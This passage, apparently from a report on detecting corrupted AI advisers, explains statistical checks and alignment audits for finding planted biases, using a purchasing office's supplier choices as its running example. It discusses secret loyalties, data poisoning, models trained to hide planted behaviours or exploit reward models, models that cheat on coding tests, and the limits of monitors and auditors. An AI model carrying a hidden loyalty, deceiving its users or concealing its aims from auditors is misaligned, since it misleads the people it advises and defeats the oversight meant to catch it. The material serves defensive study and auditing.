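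However, making a forecaster more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) generated forecasts with GPT-5.1 and a news search, and the forecasts still broke basic rules of probability. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Having a language model with no special training reconcile them also removed every violation but made the score 4.0% worse. Training a model on the forecasts, the reasoning behind them and the outcomes of past questions improved the score by 9.3%.

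Consistency and accuracy probably correlate across models because more capable models tend to be better at both. The correlation is little help in judging a capable model that someone has corrupted on one subject. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could pass several of their consistency checks by answering 50% to every question.

#### Contradictions and tampering

A failed check proves an error but is weak evidence of tampering, because models with no known corruption also fail often. Harmless changes to a question can also cause failures. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments, adding details irrelevant to the forecast could make a model's answers ten times as inconsistent.

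Passing every check is equally weak evidence that a model is clean. A theorem Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 shows that a set of forecasts allows no Dutch book exactly when some probability distribution could have produced it, and that distribution doesn't have to be the right one. Suppose A delivers late 10% of the time, but a corrupted system estimates 7%. If the system also gives A a 93% chance of being on time and a 7% chance of triggering the contract's penalty for lateness, its answers are consistent with one another. Andrews and Sarkar give an extreme case, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

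Consistency checks could still find careless corruption. If the poisoned text repeatedly says that A is punctual but never mentions A's late deliveries, the system might put A's chance of being on time at 95% and its chance of being late at 10%. A tester could then check whether such contradictions tend to favour A. Ordinary inconsistencies should favour A about as often as B, so a large excess in A's favour would be suspicious. None of these researchers ran their checks on a deliberately poisoned model, so nobody knows how often corruption leaves such contradictions.

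### Comparison with other models

The office could also put its orders to a second model. This is differential testing, which software testers use to find faults by running the same input through several similar programs. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a team that used language models to translate software and found its first silent error this way. The team tried a second model only because it was cheaper, and got a different result. According to the paper, disagreement is strong evidence that something needs checking, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness because models share training data. The paper also warns that two different outputs may both be acceptable.

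That warning applies to every close order. Two uncompromised models that each choose A half the time, independently of each other, will disagree on half of all orders, so a single disagreement is not evidence that either was compromised. The useful evidence is which supplier the tested system tends to pick when the two models disagree. Suppose it recommends A on 55% of 1,000 balanced orders and the second model does so on 50%. If their choices are otherwise independent, they disagree on 500 orders, and the tested system picks A on 275 of those and B on 225. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2.5% of the time.

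The comparison detects a tilt more easily if the two models usually judge orders alike. If they disagree on only 200 of the 1,000 orders, the same five-point tilt splits those 200 orders 125 to 75, which chance would produce less than once in 1,000 tries. The office would then know that the two models lean differently, but not which one is biased.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes using a second model to check the first model's answer. The tester runs the answer through the second model and measures how improbable each word is according to that model, which doesn't have to write an answer of its own. High values suggest an error, so a company could run the check on every query and send the doubtful ones to a person. But the method would probably not flag a recommendation to choose A over an equally good B, because such a sentence is unsurprising.

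#### When models are wrong together

A second opinion from another model is of little use if both models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, most of which had ten options, 349 models were tested and the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

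Pairs of models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models. A buyer who consulted both would have received practically one opinion.

Newer measurements support this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

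Asking a single model the same question repeatedly has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from models asked each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for most questions, and 48% of those steady answers were wrong. In a smaller check, GPT models and two of three Claude models picked the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

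Choosing models that differ more may reduce the overlap in their wrong answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similar two models' writing was by compressing their texts together. If the combined file is much smaller than the two texts compressed separately, the texts share patterns. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the pairs whose writing differed most, so even those pairs agreed more than chance would predict.

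When good models all agree on a question that has a reference answer, they are usually right. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 GPQA questions and to none of 530 mathematics problems. The researchers judged four of the six to be genuine shared errors, each caused by a convention all four models had learned, such as the usual way of reporting a chemical quantity.

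An attacker who poisons web text is trying to create such a shared convention, and if both models learned a bias from the same pages, comparing them won't reveal it. Comparison is more likely to reveal corruption that affected only one model, for example through a contractor's fine-tuning examples or an altered copy of the weights. The office should therefore choose a second model from a different developer, built on a different base model, and avoid any product fine-tuned on the same supplier's data. Kim and colleagues' figures come from questions with one right answer, so they don't show how alike models are when they choose between two acceptable options.

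### Cases with known answers

The office can also mix in some orders for which it knows the answer. It might take past orders on which one supplier's parts later failed, or write new ones in which B's offer is plainly better, and see whether the system ever recommends A. If the tester submits these orders in the normal way, among real ones, the system has fewer ways to distinguish the test from ordinary work.

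Such cases work well for detecting gross corruption but poorly for detecting slight corruption. If a bias of 0.2 raised A's share of these orders from 5% to about 6%, the tester would need about 3,600 orders to detect the change, more than four times as many as with balanced orders. Harder cases would be more sensitive, but their reference answers would be less certain.

One way round this is to make one offer slightly better than the other and worse in no respect. The two offers could be identical except that B delivers a day sooner, which makes B the right choice for anyone who prefers earlier delivery. A system that chose A fairly often would be reacting to something other than the offers. But a capable model can compare the two line by line and notice the earlier delivery. It may then choose B every time and still favour A on orders that require trading off price, speed and quality.

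Known-answer cases also need to cover the subject the attacker chose. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false medical facts into a model by altering just 1.1% of its weights. They confirmed the effect on 1,025 such facts, while the model's performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same.

Ordinary tests and training data may both cover medical topics unevenly. In the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, a public training dataset. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common, and names of particular medicines were among the rarest. A little-known drug would therefore be easier to promote through poisoned data, and a general medical exam is unlikely to mention it.

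#### Screening answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built an automatic check that needs no test questions. It compares the medical statements in a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as one from a drug to a disease it treats. The check flags statements that match no link with a warning. Artsi and colleagues report that it caught 91.9% of the harmful content in the test, and that roughly four in five of its warnings were correct. A smaller share of warnings would be correct in everyday use if harmful statements were rarer there than in the test.

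This check works on advice that nobody has marked in advance, so it goes further than a fixed exam, but it still only compares statements with known facts. If two medicines both treat high blood pressure, the graph contains a link for each, and a system that always recommends the more expensive one makes no statement that conflicts with the graph. The purchasing office could use a similar database to check that A holds the safety certificate the system mentions, but the database would not show whether the certificate should have decided the order.

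### Later outcomes

Some answers become available after the decision. If the system gives A a 95% chance of delivering on time, the office can record the forecast and wait to see whether A does. Forecasting benchmarks score models on current questions in the same way, so the outcomes can't have been in the training data.

However, the usual Brier score is poor at detecting a slight bias. Suppose A delivers on time 90% of the time. A system that always forecasts 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.0900, and one that always forecasts 95% has an expected score of 0.0925. Because the score squares errors, a bias of 5 percentage points adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, which ordinary variation between deliveries would easily hide.

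The office should instead keep the sign of each error and average the errors separately for each supplier:

average error for A = average of (forecast − outcome) over A's deliveries

In the example, this comes to 0.05. About 185 deliveries would usually be enough to show that the 95% forecasts were too high. The average error for B then helps to explain the result. If the system also overrates B by 5 points, it is too optimistic about deliveries from both A and B. If its forecasts for B are accurate, its errors favor A, which is a pattern an attacker might want.

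Even that pattern can have an innocent cause. A's service may have got worse since the developer collected the training data, leaving the system's opinion of A out of date. The office could test this by giving the system A's recent delivery record. An outdated opinion should then become more accurate, while a planted preference might not, though no experiment described here shows how a poisoned model would respond.

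#### Tossing a coin on close decisions

To see outcomes for both suppliers, the office can record the system's recommendations and then assign some of the closest orders by coin toss. This risks little because the two offers are nearly equal on those orders. The office can then check the forecasts for A and B on similar work and compare the results when it followed the recommendation with the results when it didn't.

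Suppose that on each of 1,000 close orders, the better choice saves £20, and that A is the better choice on 500 of them and B on the other 500. An honest and perfectly accurate system would save £20 per order whichever supplier it recommended. A corrupted one recommends A on A's 500 orders and on 50 of B's. Following its advice saves

(500 × £20 − 50 × £20) ÷ 550 ≈ £16.40

per order when it recommends A, and £20 when it recommends B. The office could estimate both averages from the orders it assigned by coin toss. In practice the gap would be smaller, since a slight bias would change the decision mainly on orders where the choice made almost no difference.

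In clinical trials, doctors randomly assign consenting patients to treatments when they have no good reason to prefer either one. A commander can't decide at random whether to strike a target, so evidence from random assignment is missing for some of the most serious decisions.

#### Adding up evidence over time

Few offices have hundreds of balanced orders at once, but an office can accumulate evidence as orders arrive. It can, for example, keep a running likelihood ratio, which compares how well two explanations predict the record so far. Here the two explanations are a balanced system, which recommends A half the time, and a tilted one, which recommends A 55% of the time. Each recommendation of A multiplies the ratio by 0.55 ÷ 0.50 = 1.1 in favour of the tilt, and each recommendation of B multiplies it by 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. The last column of the table shows the chance that the system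 is tilted, assuming the office considered only these two explanations and initially put the chance of a tilt at 1 in 1,000.

| Balanced orders so far | Recommendations of A | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 1.65 | 0.2% |
| 500 | 275 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 550 | 150 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 1,100 | 22,400 | 96% |

The office can check the ratio after every order without raising more false alarms. Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, guarantees that the ratio for a balanced system has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. If the office instead repeated an ordinary significance test with a 5% false alarm rate after every order, it would eventually flag almost any clean system.

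At 100 balanced orders a year, reaching the last row of the table would take 20 years. A vendor with many customers could reach it in weeks if they agreed to share their records. But the vendor might benefit from the tilt, so an industry association or an independent auditor may be better suited to keep the data.

The ratio also can't distinguish a planted bias from a justified preference. If A deserves to win 53% of the orders, the ratio will also rise slowly, reaching about 7 after 2,000 orders. Combining the running record with the swap test removes this problem. Whenever a real order arrives, the office also submits a copy with the two names exchanged, and nobody acts on the second answer. The office then counts only the orders on which the system chose A both times or B both times. With no bias, these two results should be equally common. If the system's two answers are otherwise independent,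 a b of 0.2 makes the odds on A e^(2b), or about 1.5 to 1, so about 60% of the counted orders favour A. This holds whatever q is, so the orders don't have to be balanced. The count has to restart whenever the vendor replaces the model, because evidence about the old weights is weak evidence about the new ones.

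## Audits that search for a hidden aim

The tests in the previous section start from a suspicion, such as that the system favours supplier A. An audit can start without one. The auditors, who may be people or other models, question the model, guess what it might be trying to do, and write new questions to check the guess. For example, an auditor who noticed that a purchasing system often mentions one supplier's delivery record could guess that it favours that supplier and run a swap test to find out. A fixed test puts the same questions to every model, which makes scores easy to compare but misses anything its writers didn't think of. An audit can find such things, but its result depends on the auditor's skill and on whether they can examine the model's weights or training data or can only question it.

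### Narrow and broad secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves one party's interests. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that such loyalties vary in when the model acts on them, from a fixed trigger to any situation it judges suitable. They also vary in what the model does, from giving one set reply to doing whatever it thinks will help. An ordinary backdoor is narrow in both respects. A model with a broad loyalty to supplier A might praise A in one answer, stress a rival's faults in another and answer without bias when bias would be obvious.

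A broad loyalty gives an auditor no fixed phrase to look for, but it always benefits the same party. Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) that this consistency gives defenders somewhere to start. They also mention a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour would count as a secret loyalty only if somebody had planted it on purpose.

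### The 2025 exercise

In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind exercise in which some researchers trained a model with a hidden aim and four teams tried to discover it. The aim was to exploit flaws in the reward model. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger report that simply asking the model about its aim never worked under realistic conditions.

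People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore gave the same model to an automated investigator in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The investigator could talk to the model, analyse data and use tools that read the model's internal activity. It found the aim in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

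Combining runs helps only if someone can pick out the right answer. If each run has an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs will include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time, but most of the answers will still be wrong.

### How much the auditor has to know

Lamerton and Roger tested how an auditor's prior knowledge affects the search for a secret loyalty. They used versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each altered model encouraged users with extreme views to take extreme, harmful action in favour of one politician, and otherwise behaved like a normal assistant.

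The researchers tried five fixed techniques that need no access to the weights. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, supplied the first words of its answer, and gave it the start of a supposedly private note. They had it continue plain text outside the chat format, and had it write the user's turns as well as its own. For each technique, they ran ten prompts three times each at every level of knowledge. They counted an answer only if it revealed the politician, the condition that activated the loyalty and the resulting behaviour.

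| Level | What the auditor knew | Best result for any technique on any of the three models | Overall success rate for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden aims | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | The aim may be a secret loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, and when the loyalty acts | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, and whom the loyalty favours | 17% | 3% to 6% |
| 5 | Both when it acts and whom it favours | 33% | 5% to 17% |

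The politician's name alone was enough for some success, but knowing when the loyalty acts did not help without the name. The 17% is five answers out of 30, so the differences between techniques are uncertain. Even with no successes in 150 answers, the true success rate for a model at levels 1 to 3 could be about 2%.

An auditor could learn more than the low rates at level 4 suggest. Each model's 150 answers included between five and nine genuine admissions, and one would be enough if the auditor recognised it. But models under this kind of questioning often invent hidden aims. About a third of the answers the judge model flagged were false alarms, which Lamerton and Roger could reject because they knew what they had planted.

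They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model and has another model score the transcripts. At levels 1 to 4, its scores didn't reliably separate the altered models from unaltered ones. At level 5, manual checks found the planted behaviour in eight of 20 conversations with the small model, ten of 20 with the medium model and eight of 20 with the large model. However, the unaltered small model also gave replies that looked loyal in 14 of 20 conversations. Without an unaltered model for comparison, an auditor might have mistaken such replies for proof of a planted loyalty.

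Another comparison applies a swap test to the whole audit by changing the politician's name. With the 7-billion-parameter model and full knowledge of the condition, the fixed techniques succeeded in 18% of 50 attempts for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for four other politicians. With samples this small, chance could explain the real beneficiary's lead over the closest alternative.

Trying every combination soon requires many conversations. With 20 possible beneficiaries and ten possible conditions, an auditor who held 20 conversations for each combination would need 4,000 in total. Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the parties most likely to attempt such an attack.

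The loyalty in this study was far more extreme than a slight preference for a supplier, so the detection rates don't apply directly to advice biased by such a preference. Encouragement of violence is easy to recognise, but it appeared only under narrow conditions. A mild bias without a trigger would affect ordinary answers, so an auditor wouldn't have to find the right condition. However, no single answer would look wrong. Such a model might also have no aim that questioning could reveal.

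### An audit that includes the training data

Lamerton and Roger also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read samples of the training data. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones at three poison rates, picked 100 at random from each mixture, and had the monitor rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The table shows how many of those rated 5 were poisoned. The last column gives the expected number of poisoned conversations in a random sample of 100.

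| Poison rate | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 12.5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 6.25 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 3.125 |

For models trained on these mixtures, no fixed technique succeeded in more than one of 30 attempts at level 4. An auditor who could read the data therefore had a much better chance than one who could only question the model. Even one poisoned conversation could reveal which politician to ask about.

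At the poison rates that matter for web text, most of the monitor's alarms would be false. In each sample, it gave two clean conversations the highest rating and probably caught between a third and a half of the poisoned ones. If those rates held when one conversation in 1,000 was poisoned, about 2% of its alarms would be correct, though the samples were too small for more than a rough estimate.

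The monitor detected the planted conversations even though its instruction didn't mention the politician or the planted behaviour, because encouraging violence is plainly concerning. With the same instruction, it would probably miss a review praising supplier A for prompt delivery, which looks harmless. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also warns that an attacker with access to the training process could corrupt the monitor. An auditor from outside the company would need both an independent monitor and a trustworthy copy of the data.

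### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on a wider range of models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, making four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in all. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions and a tendency to summarise information in ways that promoted the model itself.

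The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always hold ordinary conversations with the model under test. The researchers added one tool at a time and ran 16 audits per model with each tool. At the end of each audit, the auditor made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the investigator had besides conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
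| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three techniques with a helper resemble ones that found nothing in Lamerton and Roger's study until the auditor knew the politician's name. The results aren't directly comparable, because the investigator here could follow up on what it found and most of the planted behaviours were far less restricted. Self-promotion, for example, appeared in ordinary answers, and the investigator found it reliably through conversation alone. This is encouraging for detecting untriggered bias, although self-promotion has an obvious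 beneficiary and may be more open than a slight preference for A.

Favouritism that depends on the user was harder to find. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked for Anthropic, and the investigator rarely noticed this through conversation alone. When a tool had such a model write the user's messages, the model invented users who claimed to work there. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on the models that were easier to question.

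More evidence didn't always lead to better audits. Investigators with Petri summaries asked the model itself about a third as many questions, and often pursued ideas from the summaries that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. The honesty tool made models report faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between the evidence a tool provides and the investigator's success. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now dated model, so a more capable one might narrow the gap.

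#### How the training method changed the odds

Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from example conversations that showed it. The researchers also trained all of them not to admit it, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest. Across all the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of audits on models trained on documents with the weaker method, but only 22.2% on those trained on conversations with the stronger one. On that hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over just talking to the model. Tools that read or change the model's internal activity helped most on the easiest group.

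A purchasing model poisoned with slanted reviews might not resemble either group. The documents in AuditBench described the model itself, which may be why models trained on them admitted their behaviour more readily. Reviews describe the suppliers, so a model that had only learned from them that supplier A is reliable could truthfully answer that it knew of no instruction to favour A.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the investigator had instructions to find one, so the success rates don't show how often it would report one in a clean model. An audit could count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. The purchasing office could check a guess such as "the model favours supplier A" with a swap test, but it would have no such direct check for a vaguer guess, such as a general preference for large suppliers.

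### Biased medical advice

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes the experiment closest to slanted advice. A "model organism" is a model with behaviour deliberately planted for testing. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B one of three biases: a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, or to give Asian patients low doses. The models answered multiple-choice medical exam questions, and the bias was usually strong. One model chose the biased answer on 72% of the questions meant to activate its bias.

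Another language model audited 163 of these models and was scored from 1 to 5 on how well it described each model's bias. It did best on the bias about race and worst on the one about age. Its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in its reasoning before giving a biased answer. An auditor could therefore learn a good deal by reading a model's reasoning, at least for models that revealed their reasons.

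These auditors had more help than a buyer would have. Each began with ten answers given when the bias was present and knew to look for a pattern in clinical reasoning, and the exam questions had known answers. A model that leans towards A on evenly matched orders can give true reasons for its choice without citing A's name as one of them, so reading its explanations might reveal much less.

Tools that look inside the model helped with the racial bias but not always with the others. For the age bias, pushing the model's activations towards honesty lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 points.

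### Whether planted models resemble real ones

All these results come from models that researchers altered for these tests, which may be easier to detect than real cases. Researchers often plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on little else, which can leave obvious traces. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with three harmless behaviours, including a preference for Italian food. They trained 61 small models in several ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

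Szablewski and colleagues then used a tool that describes a model's activations in words. It identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's output. Working the behaviour into one stage of the model's original training also usually made it harder to find. They expect behaviour planted even earlier, such as through poisoned pretraining data, to be harder still to find, but they didn't test this. Their models had only about a billion parameters, and the comparison covers only the inspection of activations, so it doesn't show that conversation would become less effective by the same amount.

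Models with a planted aim can also be unrealistically hard to audit, because the training may damage them. Wang and colleagues describe a published test model that had learned to answer questions about buying a car with only "yes" or "no", even when asked for a reason, which left an auditor with less evidence. They retrained 80 such models in a less damaging way and found that one method of reading activations improved most in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

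In their medical models, however, how damage was related to what a model revealed depended on the bias. Models with the racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while those with the gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their ability to chat. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the damage caused the difference. But they mean that nobody can adjust a detection rate to account for unrealistic test models simply by raising or lowering it.

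In a real audit, unlike in most of these experiments, the auditor doesn't know whether anyone planted anything, so an innocent quirk can look like the work of an attacker. Sheshadri and colleagues found such a quirk in some of their own early models, which added an invented user reply to the end of an answer. They traced the quirk to a mistake in the training data, corrected the data and repeated their experiments.

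### Audits before and after release

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the process Anthropic uses to audit models before release. A person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and raised no false alarm on two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and two benign models are too few to show much about how often the process raises false alarms.

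Anthropic's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's models focused on what they might do in simulated high-stakes situations, not on ordinary use. That is a sensible way to look for sabotage, but a slight preference for one supplier over another would appear in the routine questions that the evaluation left out.

Simulations also differ from real work in ways that a model might notice. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well Petri's conversations passed for real use. The realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and program code to work with. The models cheated on the coding tasks about as often as before, but the added realism might change the result for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

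### What a buyer can contribute

A developer auditing a general-purpose model would have to consider thousands of possible beneficiaries, but the purchasing office can start with the suppliers that bid for its orders. That puts the office close to level 4 in Lamerton and Roger's study without any inside information. The office can also use its own past orders as test material, which avoids the artificial situations that Petri tends to create.

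Checking many suppliers increases the risk of a false alarm. If the office tests 20 suppliers with a 5% false alarm rate for each, it will get one false alarm on average even if the system is clean. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per supplier keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but each test then needs more orders. The beneficiary may also be someone who isn't bidding, such as a parts maker whose products several suppliers use.

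The office could also ask the vendor for the model it fine-tuned to make the purchasing system, and give both models the same orders. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results when they could compare a model with a reference version, but they note that many frontier models have no natural reference. If the reference model recommends A on 50% of balanced orders and the purchasing system recommends it on 55%, the fine-tuning probably caused the difference. Like a comparison of weights, this test would miss a preference planted before fine-tuning.

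With access to the fine-tuning data, the office could find out what caused such a change. It could collect every example that mentions A or a competitor and see who wrote them, rather than ask a monitor for anything "concerning", as Lamerton and Roger did. If most of the praise for A came from one contractor, the vendor would know whose examples to leave out when retraining the model.

Vendors may be reluctant to share any of this, and the party with the best access may have the least reason to look. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that US agencies have every reason to search for a loyalty to an AI company or a foreign state, but that officials in the executive branch have no such incentive to search for one that favours the executive itself. Similarly, if the purchasing system's vendor earned a commission on A's sales, it would have little incentive to audit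 the system for a loyalty to A.
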